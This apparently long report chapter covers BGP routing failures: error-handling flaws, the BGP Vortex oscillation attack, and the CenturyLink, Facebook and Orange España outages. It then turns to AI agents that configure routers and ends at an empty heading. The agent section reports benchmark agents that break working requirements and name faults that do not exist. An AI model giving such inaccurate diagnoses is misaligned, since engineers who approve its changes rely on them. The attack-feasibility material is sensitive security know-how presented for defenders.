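An announcement contains one or more prefixes and attributes that describe them. These attributes include the list of AS numbers in the path and the Only-to-Customer mark. Engineers keep adding new attributes, but nobody can upgrade every router at once, so the protocol lets an attribute's designers flag it so that routers that don't support it copy it to their neighbours unchanged. In *Grave flaws in BGP Error handling* (2023), Ben Cartwright-Cox, who runs the monitoring service bgp.tools and writes as benjojo, admits that this looks like a terrible idea but says it has arguably made new BGP features possible.

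This flag causes trouble because the 2006 BGP standard requires a router to close the session when it detects an error in an attribute. That is reasonable if the neighbour on the session made the error, but the neighbour may only have passed on an attribute from a distant network.

Suppose the company from the earlier examples, AS 64496, announces its own /16 with a damaged attribute. Routers at its provider, AS 64497, and at the national carrier, AS 64498, do not support the attribute, so they pass it on. The university's router does support it, detects the error and closes its session with the carrier. The university loses its route to the company and the million or so other routes the carrier supplied.

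Buying transit from a second carrier may not help, because that carrier probably passes on the same message, and the university's router then closes that session too. Routers normally restart a closed session within seconds or minutes. Both carriers then send their routes again, including the damaged one, and the university goes offline again. This can happen without anyone at the company knowing that the university exists.

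In *Large scale BGP failure in early 90's* (2025), a post to an internet history mailing list, Matt Mathis recalled an early version of this problem and asked whether anyone had written it up. By his account, a router maker was testing a new feature, and its test route locked up every router that ran a program called gated. These routers forwarded the route before they locked up, so it spread everywhere. The failure took out NSFNET, the main American research network at the time, and many other networks.

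### The Brazilian announcement of 2 June 2023

On 2 June 2023, a small Brazilian network announced one of its routes with a corrupted attribute. The attribute belonged to a feature that was still being standardised, so many routers did not support it and passed it on. Juniper routers with fairly recent software did support it, and by default they closed the session on which they received it.

The effects appeared thousands of miles from Brazil. Cartwright-Cox names the carrier COLT as heavily affected and says the same appears to have happened to several others. He does not count the affected networks or estimate how many people lost a connection. He also does not accuse the Brazilian network of sending the corrupted attribute on purpose, which would be an odd thing to do to its own provider.

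### The remedy in RFC 7606

Eight years earlier, *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (RFC 7606; Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015) had described both the danger and a remedy. It points out that routers may copy a faulty message many times before any router checks it. A single mistake can then close many sessions at once, none of which belong to the network that made it.

Under RFC 7606, routers should keep the session open in most such cases and act as if the neighbour had withdrawn the routes in the faulty message. The university in the example would lose only its route to the company. If the damaged attribute doesn't affect which route a router chooses, the router may in some cases discard only the attribute and keep the route.

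A router that ignored the faulty message could keep sending packets along a path that the neighbour no longer offers, because the message may replace an earlier route.

The remedy may make the destinations in the faulty message unreachable. If the error occurs on a session between two routers inside the same network, those routers may send packets along conflicting routes, which can cause long-lasting loops. Chen and colleagues expect this to be rare and consider it less harmful than closing sessions.

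A router can treat routes as withdrawn only if it can read which addresses the message concerns. Otherwise, it still has to close the session or take another drastic step. *NLRI Error handling* (Decraene and Scudder, 2025) proposes an update to RFC 7606 that deals with errors in the part of the message that lists the addresses.

### How router makers answered in 2023

After the Brazilian incident, Cartwright-Cox wrote a fuzzer, a program that feeds random data to other software until something fails. He ran it against routers in his own isolated laboratory. He placed another router running BIRD, a free routing program that many internet exchanges use, between the fuzzer and each router he tested. BIRD discarded the messages that an ordinary network would have stopped, so the test routers received only messages likely to pass from network to network.

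| Router software | What the tests found | The maker's response by August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Juniper | Another way to close sessions, unlikely to spread far | Advised customers to turn on error tolerance; a corrected release was expected |
| Nokia | Many ways, probably able to spread widely | Advised customers to change a setting; no known plan to correct the software |
| Extreme Networks | Two ways, able to spread widely | Declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability |
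| FRR, a free program | One way, although FRR tries to follow RFC 7606 | Acknowledged the flaw; had not fixed it |
| OpenBGPD, a free program | One way, in its new support for the Only-to-Customer mark | Fixed it very quickly |

The OpenBGPD flaw is awkward for defenders because the mark involved is meant to prevent route leaks. Every new feature, even a protective one, requires more code to read messages from unknown networks.

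Extreme argued that its routers followed the original standard and that customers had knowingly bought equipment without support for RFC 7606. That fairly described what the company had promised, but it did not help people whose provider used the equipment. Cartwright-Cox found it more effective to warn operators directly. Several national providers, one large content delivery network and two of the largest carriers changed their settings as a result.

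CERT/CC's *Multiple BGP implementations are vulnerable to improperly formatted BGP updates* (2023), a notice from the American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, lists six of 106 vendors as affected, 25 as not affected and 75 as unknown. The list is a poor guide to which vendors' routers are vulnerable. It lists Nokia as unknown, although the same notice recommends a protective setting for Nokia's routers, and it lists Extreme as not affected based on Extreme's own argument about standards.

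The notice is more useful for showing how flaws spread through shared components. Red Hat's Linux was affected because it includes FRR, and F5's products were affected because they include a routing program from another company, IP Infusion. Operators may therefore be running vulnerable code that they didn't choose.

### The incident of 20 May 2025

At about 07:00 UTC on 20 May 2025, another damaged attribute spread through the global routing system. It belonged to a feature meant for use inside a single network. *BGP handling bug causes widespread internet routing instability* (benjojo, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the routes that operators send to bgp.tools.

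Correctly configured routers from Cisco and Nokia filtered out the damage. Juniper's routers kept their sessions open and passed the damaged message to their neighbours, while Arista's routers closed the sessions on which they received it. Many carriers use Juniper equipment, so a company with an Arista router could lose its internet connection for up to about ten minutes if its provider used Juniper routers. The message also reached many internet exchanges, where route servers running BIRD relayed it because BIRD does not support the attribute.

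The error-tolerance setting that Juniper had recommended in 2023 protected the router that used it but not the next network. CERT/CC's 2023 notice had listed Arista as not affected, which may have been true of the flaws known then but did not rule out problems with later ones. Arista has since changed the behaviour, according to a 2026 article from LACNIC, the address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean.

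Cartwright-Cox counted around 100 networks whose routes changed unusually often for their size just after the message appeared. LACNIC's article names Starlink, Disney, Zscaler and ByteDance among them. The bgp.tools collector normally received 20,000 to 30,000 messages a second, but the rate rose to well over 150,000 during the incident. LACNIC's article gives more than 150,000 updates within ten seconds, which is fewer than the collector normally receives in that time, so that figure is probably a misreading of the per-second rate.

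The two accounts also disagree about the source. LACNIC's article says a network in the Asia-Pacific region originated the faulty message. Cartwright-Cox thinks a carrier added the attribute along the way, because the faulty messages came from several origins and the same prefixes also reached him undamaged by another path. That evidence fits his explanation better than LACNIC's. He narrows the likely source to two networks, Starcloud and Hutchison, and suggests that somebody configured a session with an outside network as an internal one.

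Nobody knows how many networks would withstand another such message, because operators keep their error-handling settings and filters private, and a router said to follow RFC 7606 may still contain a flaw, as FRR's did. In an article summarising a survey by researchers in Italy, LACNIC asks operators whether compliance is now good enough and describes the available defences as "local, reactive, and unverifiable by the party that suffers the consequences".

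### BGP Vortex

The 2023 and 2025 incidents each involved a damaged message, but Stöger, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2025) claim in *BGP Vortex* that an attacker could cause widespread trouble with three announcements that break no rules. Since the messages are legitimate, neither RPKI nor BGPsec would block them.

Their idea relies on labels called BGP communities, which let a customer ask a provider to handle its routes differently, for example to steer traffic onto another link. Earlier researchers had shown that routing stabilizes if every network follows certain rules about which routes it prefers. But some of these labels let a customer override those rules inside another network. With the right combination, three connected carriers keep switching between two routes to the same prefix, because each carrier's change leads another to change its route. Every switch also produces new announcements,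 which spread to other networks.

APNIC's scenario of a storm of updates, described at the beginning, assumed that every network misbehaved at once. BGP Vortex proposes how a single attacker might produce a similar storm.

*BGP Vortex* (Stöger, 2026), a summary for the Internet Society, reports that, according to public data, 21 of the 30 largest networks support the necessary labels. If an attacker set off every possible oscillation among them, up to 96% of all ASes would receive the resulting updates, at a median rate of 5,200 to 32,000 a second, compared with a typical rate of 2.3. In a small laboratory network, one oscillation delayed the spread of new routes by up to 40 seconds and caused outages of about 37 seconds.

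The 96% is the share of networks that would receive extra messages. The calculation does not show that these networks would lose their connections, because that depends on whether their routers could keep up.

In October 2025, Martin Tonusoo started a thread titled *mitigations for the BGP vortex attack* on NANOG, a mailing list for North American network operators. Tom Beecher called the attack theoretically possible but highly implausible. He objected that an attacker would have to pay for connections to three particular carriers, that routers would combine many changes into one message, and that the laboratory machines were far weaker than carriers' equipment. Matthew Petach answered the first objection by pointing to the paper's appendix, which describes a cheaper approach that needs only one connection.

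Petach objected to the comparison with 2.3 updates a second because traffic on a quiet day does not show how much a router can handle. When a session with a provider drops and returns, a router has to process more than a million updates within minutes. He expected his own core routers to manage at least 200,000 a minute, or about 3,300 a second, which is below the lower of the researchers' two medians. His argument shows that 2.3 updates a second is a poor baseline, but it does not show that routers could withstand the predicted flood for hours.

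Tonusoo tried to repeat the laboratory test. With BIRD on every router, he saw well over 10,000 updates a second, yet new routes still arrived within a few hundred milliseconds. When he switched the last router to FRR, which the researchers had used, he saw delays of more than ten seconds. He and Petach also noticed that the original test made FRR record every update, which slows it down. The oscillation therefore does occur in the laboratory, but the damage depends on the router software and perhaps partly on how the researchers measured it.

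Job Snijders suggested a partial remedy, which is to make routers wait a second or two between successive announcements of the same route. When Tonusoo tried a similar one-second delay on an older Juniper router, the flood fell from about 5,900 updates a second to 1,700, and new routes took between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds to arrive. Stöger accepts that such limits help but says they slow the oscillation without removing its cause, and also delay legitimate changes.

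Carriers could remove the cause by refusing the harmful combination of labels. Tonusoo found the combination rare in public data on three large carriers' routes, so refusing it would affect few customers. In *Policy Hardening and BGP Enhancements for Vortex Attack Mitigation*, Kanoi Dutta and Varahabhotla propose changes to routers that would stop labels on outside routes from altering preferences and would set unstable routes aside. Stöger and colleagues also recommend SCION, a proposed replacement for today's routing system that would take far longer to deploy than a timer. Snijders was openly sceptical of a paper that promoted such a replacement.

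### Flaws that people have found with AI

Software that reads BGP messages has a long record of errors. *Route to Bugs* (dos Santos, 2023) classified 123 published flaws and found that 82% could stop a router or its sessions from working, while 6% could let an attacker run code on the router. About 62% were in products from Juniper or Cisco, partly because operators use these products widely and researchers study them closely.

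Researchers began using large language models to look for such errors before the current generation of agents. In *Extremal Testing for Network Software using LLMs* (2025), a model proposed rules that valid BGP input should obey, then wrote tests at the edges of those rules. The researchers ran the tests on FRR, GoBGP (another free program) and a simulator, and compared the results. They found few differences, all minor, and GoBGP's developers acknowledged one.

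A year later, *CornerCase* (2026) automated more of the process and reported 42 bugs across five protocols. For BGP, it concentrated on confederations, in which an operator divides a large network into smaller ASes that appear as one from outside. Ninety-eight tests produced 64 disagreements between programs, which automatic sorting reduced to 20 candidates for people to inspect. The confirmed bugs included errors in detecting loops and in handling sessions. Outsiders have little opportunity to exploit these bugs because confederations operate inside an operator's own network.

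Maria Matejka, who leads the BIRD team, says it is receiving far more bug reports than it can handle. *BIRD/BIRD2* (Yefihmov, 2026) quotes another participant's figure from a conference talk of 70 reports between the start of 2026 and 19 May. About 9% were valid, which would be six real flaws. In *And AI-based bug hunters have arrived at BIRD*, Matejka estimates that a repeated report takes 15 minutes of work, while a new one that is not obviously nonsense takes four hours of a senior developer's time. She had also used AI to find five obscure bugs in one week and expected to need half a week to fix them.

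One flaw became public on 2 June 2026, before the team had released a fix. The person who disclosed it had reported it a month earlier and said the team did not plan to fix it, which Matejka denied. In her reply to Duncan (2026), in *BIRD/BIRD2*, she wrote that at least five people had found the same flaw within several weeks, while other reports from language models swamped the team. She did not say that AI had found this flaw, though her phrase "other LLM reports" suggests it. Ordinary filtering, which operators should have in place anyway, prevents the crash.

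The flaw matters less than the fact that it was found five times in a few weeks. When many people run similar tools on the same free software, developers can no longer assume that a flaw they keep secret while preparing a fix is unknown to attackers.

AI has probably found more flaws than the public record shows. Anthropic, an AI company, withheld details of over 99% of the flaws its model Claude Mythos Preview had found, because they had not yet been fixed, and it did not say whether any were in routing software. Public notices also often omit how a flaw was found. Two examples are Red Hat's *CVE-2026-37460*, which describes a way to disable FRR with a faulty update, and an October 2025 record of a Juniper crash, reprinted in Intruder's *BGP vulnerabilities*.

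The most worrying discoveries so far did not require AI. In 2023, Cartwright-Cox found ways to close sessions on five makes of router, working alone with random data and equipment he already had. An AI agent could let less skilled people do this work, and could test new releases as they appear.

### A shared flaw compared with a false announcement

An attacker with a suitable router flaw would get a route accepted much more easily than a hijacker does, because the route can be genuine, with a valid ROA and a correct path, and routers don't have to prefer it over anyone else's. The damage also extends well beyond the prefix in the message. A network that has signed all its routes and filters all its customers is still exposed if its routers have the flaw.

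A message like this can disrupt many networks only with an unusual mixture of software, in which carriers' routers pass it on and other networks' routers close their sessions on receiving it. If every router closed its session, the attacker's own provider would do so first, and the message would go no further. The disruption is also limited if only a few networks run the vulnerable version. CZ.NIC's *Crashing BIRD 3 by sending a Notification (CVE-2025-59688)* (2025), by BIRD's developers, describes the impact of a remote crash as probably low because many operators still ran BIRD 2, which did not have the flaw.

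Sustaining the disruption is harder. Sessions keep closing for as long as the damaged route remains in neighbours' tables, but the first carrier can stop this everywhere by rejecting that route. Using the flaw also reveals it, so the router's maker can then fix it and operators can filter the message that triggers it. An attacker who wanted to keep networks offline for days would need several flaws, or several sessions from which to send the same message again.

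Cartwright-Cox believes that, with extra engineering, such messages could cut large parts of the internet off from one another. That is plausible if the flaw affects the routers that connect large carriers to each other, and such messages would then be a stronger means of regional disruption than any hijack described so far. But the 2025 message affected only around 100 of more than 77,000 networks, mostly for minutes, and Cartwright-Cox's account of the 2023 incident does not describe a whole region losing its connections.

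LACNIC's article argues that as origin validation makes hijacks less rewarding, attackers have more reason to turn to weaknesses that validation doesn't cover. It also says that almost every incident of this kind has an innocent explanation, so it may overstate the risk. Operators can reduce the risk by having route servers remove unexpected attributes before relaying routes. This would have kept the 2025 message from reaching the exchange's members, whether somebody sent it by mistake or on purpose.

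## Networks cut off through their own controls: CenturyLink, Facebook and Orange España

A network's staff can cut it off from the internet by entering a wrong instruction, and so can an intruder who logs in as one of them. Neither requires a hijack, a leak or a damaged message from outside, and other networks treat the result as the rightful holder's decision. The carrier CenturyLink cut itself off by mistake in 2020, and Facebook did the same in 2021. In January 2024 an intruder used a stolen password to cut off Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator.

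### CenturyLink, 30 August 2020

CenturyLink ran the backbone of Level 3, the carrier that had spread Telekom Malaysia's leak in 2015. A customer made a routine request to block traffic from one IP address. CenturyLink used Flowspec, an extension to BGP that distributes filtering rules to a network's routers in the same way as routes. According to Medina and Kesavan's *CenturyLink / Level 3 Outage Analysis*, CenturyLink later told its customers that somebody had entered the rule with wildcards instead of the single address, and that the safeguards that should have caught the error had failed.

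CenturyLink confirmed, in a summary reproduced in Qrator's *(Yet another one) CenturyLink BGP incident and the blinking Internet*, that the rule stopped its routers from opening BGP sessions. Medina and Kesavan, who wrote for ThousandEyes, think the routers were then caught in a loop. A router that applied the rule lost its sessions, and because the rule had arrived over BGP, it lost the rule too. It then reopened the sessions and received the routes and rules again, until it reached the bad rule and lost its sessions again.

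Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had guessed at the same loop on the day of the outage, in his post *August 30th 2020* (Prince, 2020). The worldwide volume of BGP updates had risen from at most 2 megabytes every 15 minutes to more than 26 and stayed high, whereas a rule that closed every session once would have caused a single burst.

Cloudflare saw worldwide traffic fall by 3.5%, almost entirely because CenturyLink's internet customers across the United States had gone offline, which makes the outage a regional disruption. It began at about 6 a.m. on a Sunday in New York, so the same mistake on a weekday afternoon would probably have cut a larger share of worldwide traffic. Hosting companies that bought transit only from CenturyLink became unreachable from everywhere. India and Russia both received gold in an online Chess Olympiad after players lost their connections during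 the final.

Prince dates the recovery to around 14:30 UTC, about four and a half hours after the start, while Medina and Kesavan put the end at about 15:30. The times probably differ because the recovery was gradual. *CenturyLink Outage Causing Internet Wide Problems* (Ullrich, 2020) quotes an update from about 15:00 in which CenturyLink was still telling customers that they might have to reset their own sessions.

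### The routes that CenturyLink would not withdraw

When a provider fails, a customer with a second provider normally withdraws its routes from the first, and traffic moves to the second. Many of CenturyLink's customers tried this, and some shut down the link altogether, but CenturyLink kept announcing their old routes to its peers. Packets that followed those routes reached CenturyLink and were lost. Medina and Kesavan compare the effect to a hijack, but these routes had been genuine until that morning and still passed origin validation.

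Randy Bush told other network operators that he thought the stuck routes had done more damage than the filtering rule, and complained that CenturyLink's formal report ignored those routes. Schmidt (2020), in *Major Level3 (CenturyLink) Issues*, urged customers to reopen their support tickets and ask why. Medina and Kesavan suspect that overloaded routers could not process the withdrawals. Warren Kumari doubted that the full story would ever come out, and Lewis (2020) replied that CenturyLink's own engineers might not fully understand what had happened.

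Some customers worked around the outage. The conferencing service GoToMeeting had announced its routes only through CenturyLink, but switched to a backup provider, GTT, soon after the outage began. The old routes through CenturyLink remained, but most networks happened to prefer the ones through GTT. The restaurant-booking service OpenTable lost packets for the whole outage. Companies with large enough address blocks could have announced more-specific routes through another provider, as YouTube did in 2008. They could also have stopped accepting CenturyLink's routes, so that their replies to users took a working path.

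Cloudflare's systems rerouted traffic automatically. Within eight minutes they had stopped using CenturyLink in all 48 cities where the two networks connect, and connection errors fell to about a quarter of their peak. Most of the remaining errors involved destinations that had no other provider or for which CenturyLink was still announcing old routes.

Other carriers eventually disconnected from CenturyLink. NTT began routing through a different carrier at 13:00 UTC, three hours into the outage. About an hour later, CenturyLink asked another carrier, Telia, to disconnect, which reduced the number of updates CenturyLink's routers had to process. CenturyLink finally blocked the bad rule with a configuration change across its whole network.

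### Facebook, 4 October 2021

During routine maintenance, somebody at Facebook ran a command to check spare capacity on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command took down every backbone connection. According to Facebook (2021), an audit tool should have stopped it but had a bug.

Facebook's name servers translate names such as facebook.com into IP addresses. They are at smaller sites between the backbone and the rest of the internet. If a site cannot reach the data centres, it withdraws the BGP routes to its name servers. This is a sensible precaution when one site is faulty, because the others keep answering. But on 4 October all the sites lost contact with the data centres at once, so they all withdrew their routes. The name servers were still running, but nobody outside could reach them.

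The ISP Column (2021), a commentary published by APNIC, notes that briefly losing the routes to name servers is not normally a problem. Other servers keep copies of recent answers, but those copies expire. This outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk from Meta, Facebook's parent company.

Engineers could not reach the data centres over the company's network, and their out-of-band access, a separate connection for emergencies, was also down. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate depended on the same name servers. The ISP Column quotes a source who told NBC that everyone was "just sort of standing around".

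Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. The buildings were hard to enter, and the equipment was hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considers the tradeoff worthwhile, because the measures protect it every day and it should rarely need to make such a repair.

After reconnecting the backbone, Facebook restored its services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of all traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook drew on its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline on purpose, though it had never rehearsed the loss of the entire backbone. Facebook's users could reach the rest of the internet throughout, so the outage was not large-scale disruption.

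### Orange España, 3 January 2024

Orange España's account at RIPE NCC had the password "ripeadmin" and no two-factor authentication. Hudson Rock, a company that sells protection against stolen logins, traced the password's theft to malware that infected an employee's computer in September 2023. The password later appeared in a public collection of stolen credentials.

Whoever controlled the account could sign ROAs for the company's addresses. Madory's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* found that Orange España had apparently never used the account to sign any, although other parts of Orange had signed some on its behalf. RPKI validation therefore classed many of its routes as "not found".

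The intruder began experimenting at 09:28 UTC. One early ROA listed the right network but was too strict, so it made many of Orange's more-specific routes invalid. Within minutes, the intruder signed more ROAs that made almost all of those routes valid again. Another ROA listed the wrong network but had no effect, because a correct one already covered the same block.

In the early afternoon the intruder signed ROAs that named an unrelated network, AS49581, as the only legitimate origin of two /12 blocks, which together contain about 2.1 million addresses. Orange was announcing more than a thousand routes inside those blocks. All of those routes became invalid, although Orange was announcing them as before, and networks that reject invalid routes stopped using them. The intruder had changed only the signed statements about Orange's addresses. The Record's *Major Spanish mobile carrier suffers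 three-hour outage after account takeover* incorrectly describes the intruder as changing the AS number associated with those addresses.

The number of Orange's routes in the global table fell from around 9,200 to 7,400, about a fifth. Traffic fell by half, according to Cloudflare figures reported by The Record. In Kentik's data, the drop lasted from 14:20 to 18:00 UTC, while Cloudflare's *Q1 2024 Internet disruption summary* (2024) gives 14:45 to 17:45. In *Signed but not secure* (benjojo, 2024), Cartwright-Cox writes that most of Orange's estimated nine million or more customers could not reach many websites. People on other Spanish networks kept their connections, so the incident is on the border between the loss of one network and a regional disruption.

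Networks fetch ROAs at different intervals, which delayed both the damage and the repair. Cartwright-Cox estimates that the intruder signed the harmful ROAs at about 13:50, and he saw networks begin to drop one affected prefix at 14:11. Madory puts the signing at about 14:20. After Orange recovered the account and signed correct ROAs, networks began to restore the prefix at 17:47, and most took about another hour to do so.

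### Networks that ignored the false ROAs

At the height of the outage, nearly a third of the networks that feed bgp.tools still had a path to the affected addresses. Some of them, including Deutsche Telekom, did not validate routes at the time. Orange's international network, AS5511, apparently did not validate routes from its Spanish subsidiary. Cloudflare validated the routes and rejected them, and the transit providers it would normally have fallen back on also rejected them. Deutsche Telekom has since announced that it validates routes, so the same false ROAs would probably do more damage today.

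Amazon's cloud service also validates routes, yet it could still send data to Orange. Somebody familiar with the system told Cartwright-Cox that Amazon does not treat a route as invalid if rejecting it would shift a large amount of traffic. As far as he could tell, the exception had never taken effect before. He does not recommend it to other operators, because it is complicated to maintain and could let in a hijack. An operator that learns of a false ROA can instead set its validator to ignore it, but that repairs the route only for its own network and customers.

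Orange's quick repair left more than a thousand routes invalid until 8 January because its new ROAs for the large blocks did not allow more-specific routes. Traffic still arrived because Orange was also announcing the large blocks, which were valid. Orange then raised the permitted prefix length to /24, which corrected the remaining routes but also created the kind of loose ROA that an attacker used against Softaculous in 2026.

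### What RIPE NCC changed

According to CENIC's *Three quick guidelines to help your organization stay safe from RPKI-related hacking*, the intruder had changed the account's password, so Orange could not log in and delete the false ROAs. RIPE NCC restored Orange's access. In *RIPE NCC Access*, Clement (2024) thanked the registry's staff on behalf of Orange for reacting quickly that evening.

Since 2014, RIPE NCC had offered two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. But it was optional, and Kisteleki (2024) acknowledges in *RIPE NCC SSO 2FA* that not everyone used it. The registry had asked members to turn it on after an earlier attack in which somebody tried stolen passwords on its login system (Security Affairs, *RIPE NCC credential stuffing attack*). ARIN, the North American registry, had already moved to enforce two-factor login. RIPE NCC made it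 compulsory on 27 March 2024 and later allowed passkeys and hardware keys as the second proof.

Other members were also at risk. RIPE NCC (2024) found that the passwords of 870 accounts were public. It had already discovered and reset about half of them. Among the 870 accounts, 104 were linked to the accounts of member organisations that manage address blocks. Attackers may have broken into another eight accounts by repeatedly guessing passwords. The registry now requires longer passwords, blocks repeated guesses and automatically resets passwords that appear in public leaks. It has also stopped users from changing the email address linked to an account.

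Two-factor login prevents a person or an AI agent from logging in with only a stolen password, but it does not stop an intruder who controls a computer where an employee is already logged in.

### Why routing defences did not help

Facebook withdrew its own routes, which no routing defence can prevent. CenturyLink's bad rule spread inside its own network, where its neighbours' filters had no effect. The intruder at Orange España used a routing defence, origin validation, to make other networks reject Orange's own routes.

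ASPA will probably have the same weakness. An intruder could sign a list that leaves out a network's real transit providers, and networks that check paths would then reject the genuine routes. More checking cannot solve this, because the checks rely on what is signed in the holder's name. Madory argues that RPKI did not cause the outage, any more than a router would if an intruder logged in and switched off its connections. That is fair, but a registry password now deserves as much protection as the login to a core router.

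The Orange attack also needed less access than a hijack. The intruder had no BGP session or AS number and did not have to deceive a transit provider. Other networks' routers accepted the change automatically.

The main limit on this kind of disruption is its reach. A registry account can sign ROAs only for its holder's addresses, and Facebook's command affected only Facebook's own services. RIPE NCC has more than 20,000 members, so the 104 exposed accounts belonged to at most about 0.5% of them. An attacker who used all the accounts on the same day would probably have caused many small outages, unless one of the accounts belonged to a large carrier.

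CenturyLink harmed others because it carried their traffic, and an intruder inside a large carrier could repeat its mistake on purpose. An outsider could also cause the same failure if a carrier accepted Flowspec rules from its customers without checking them. Prince notes that many providers accept rules from customers, and he wondered whether a customer had sent the rule behind this outage, though CenturyLink's later explanation points to its own error. But losing CenturyLink, one of the world's largest carriers, removed only 3.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare saw. An attack on most of the internet would have to disable several carriers at once, each with its own equipment and procedures.

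The owners also recovered control within about six hours in every case. An intruder can delay them by changing passwords, as the one at Orange did, or by disabling the tools that engineers need. But the owners still have their buildings and equipment, and can prove their identity to the registry. If staff can travel to the routers, an intruder who works only over the network will find it hard to keep them out for long.

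### Out-of-band access, staged changes and automatic rollback

Out-of-band access lets engineers reach a router without using the network it belongs to. Typically, a small device plugs into the router's maintenance port and connects to the engineers over a mobile link or another company's line. This works only if nothing along the way depends on the failed network. If engineers need the company's own name servers to find the device, or its central login system to open it, they lose access when the network fails. Facebook has not explained why its emergency access failed. BTW Media says a credible repair would require evidence that includes out-of-band access for employees and drills for the loss of the whole backbone.

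In a staged change, an operator applies new settings to one router or site, then moves on to the next group if sessions stay open and traffic looks normal. If CenturyLink had tried its rule on a single router first, that router would have lost its sessions while the rest of the network kept working. But operators using Flowspec have a reason to skip stages, because they want a rule against a flood of attack traffic to take effect everywhere within seconds. Automatic checks can reject dangerous rules with little delay, but CenturyLink's safeguards and Facebook's audit tool both failed. Stages limit the harm from mistakes that such checks miss.

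With automatic rollback, a router saves its old settings when it applies new ones, and restores them if nobody confirms the change within a few minutes. An engineer who has accidentally cut their own connection cannot confirm the change, so the connection comes back without a visit to the site. If Facebook's command had changed settings that its routers could restore this way, the backbone might have returned within minutes.

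A timer that deleted the bad rule from each router would not have ended CenturyLink's outage. If the suspected loop occurred, the routers were already losing the rule whenever their sessions closed and receiving it again when they reconnected. CenturyLink had to stop the rule at its source or block it on every router.

For Orange, the equivalent safeguard would have been at the registry. The intruder's first changes came more than four hours before the harmful ones, so an alert about every new ROA could have given Orange time to lock the account. A registry could also delay any ROA that would invalidate routes already in use. This would sometimes hold up a legitimate correction, so address holders would need a quick way to confirm urgent changes.

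Rollback and staging work better against mistakes than against intruders. Someone with an engineer's login can confirm a harmful change before the rollback timer runs out, or skip the trial on one router. An operator can make this harder by requiring a second person to approve any change that affects many routers at once, including changes proposed by an AI system with authorised access.

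## AI systems that configure routers and watch for hijacks

An AI agent authorised to change an operator's routers could cause an outage by entering a wrong command, as engineers' mistakes did at CenturyLink and Facebook, without a stolen password or a careless provider. The likelihood depends on how much authority operators have given these agents and how reliably the agents use it. The same kind of model could also help defenders by spotting a hijack or leak sooner than people do.

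### Read access and write access

An agent with read access can search a network's logs, routing tables and configuration files and tell an engineer what it finds. With write access, it can also change the configuration. Some systems draft changes that a person has to approve.

Some of the largest internet companies already use language models to run their networks. Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, name three systems in production. ByteDance's NetAssistant and Alibaba's BiAn help engineers find faults, and Meta's Confucius manages networks based on engineers' descriptions of what they want. Asadli and colleagues add that fear of catastrophic outages still limits adoption.

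*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work published up to August 2026. It found fairly strong evidence that language models can retrieve information and diagnose faults, but much less evidence about systems that change configurations. None of the audited systems had broad closed-loop control, in which an agent keeps making changes and checking the results by itself.

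Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) write in *NetConfArena* that few operators would let an agent configure a production network directly. This is their judgement rather than a poll result. An operator that had connected an agent to its border routers would have little reason to announce it, so practice may be ahead of the published research.

### How often a repair breaks something else

Asadli and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested agents on 231 faulty networks from Cornetto, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026). The benchmark's designers took maps of real networks, gave every router a correct configuration, and inserted up to eight faults. The largest network had 754 routers and 200,000 lines of configuration. On average, the faults changed less than 1% of the lines, but in the worst case they broke about half of the network's requirements,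 such as "this router must be able to reach 10.0.0.0/8".

Eleven types of fault involve BGP. One removes the filter on outgoing routes, so internal routes leak to outside networks. Another swaps the incoming and outgoing filters, and a third withdraws a prefix that the network should announce.

The agents could list the routers, read any configuration file, look at the network map and the broken requirements, edit files and undo their edits. In some runs they could also use Batfish, a program that calculates from the configuration files where each router would send packets. Each agent had 30 steps.

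The researchers scored individual requirements rather than whole repairs. Suppose a fault breaks 20 requirements, and an agent restores 15 of them but breaks five others. The fix score is 15 out of the 25 affected requirements, or 60%, and the regression score is five out of 25, or 20%.

| Model and set-up | Fix score | Regression score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, single answer without tools | 33.9% | 13.3% |
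| GPT-5 mini, agent without Batfish | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with Batfish | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, agent with Batfish and all information supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent without Batfish | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent with Batfish | 20.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, agent with Batfish and all information supplied at the start | 14.8% | 8.3% |

The researchers compared these set-ups only for GPT-5 mini and Qwen3.5-9B, the best closed and best open-source models in their main test, which also included GLM-4.7 and Gemma 4 E4B. Even the best set-up restored less than half of what was broken. Access to Batfish reduced the new damage for both models but lowered GPT-5 mini's fix score, perhaps because the model became more cautious about editing.

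A regression score of 1.3% means that in a network with 1,000 broken requirements, the agent would have broken about 13 that previously worked, any one of which might matter more than the original fault. The score is not the share of repairs that did harm. GPT-5 mini is a small, cheap model, so stronger ones would probably do better. But the agents in the test had the advantage of receiving an exact list of what was broken.

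The agents were worse at explaining faults than at fixing them. Their written diagnoses were generally less accurate than the ones the same models gave in a single answer without tools, because the agents named more faults that did not exist. An engineer who has to approve a change will probably rely on the written diagnosis.

NetConfArena, published in August 2026, is closer to an engineer's daily work. Its agents type commands into emulated routers that run manufacturers' own software, see the response and try again. Hidden tests then check how the network behaves. Liu and colleagues recorded 3,840 attempts at 480 tasks. Agents built on the strongest models solved many tasks, but their reliability varied between settings. Weaker models could often produce the right commands but failed for other reasons, such as ignoring part of the instructions or stopping after an unexpected response.

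*NetAgentBench* (2026) has only five tasks, but two involve BGP, and the paper rates both as expert level. In one, the agent connects a company to two internet providers. An agent that did this without a correct outgoing filter could cause a leak like the one in 2019, when Allegheny Technologies, which also had two providers, leaked routes to Verizon.

### An AI coding tool at Amazon

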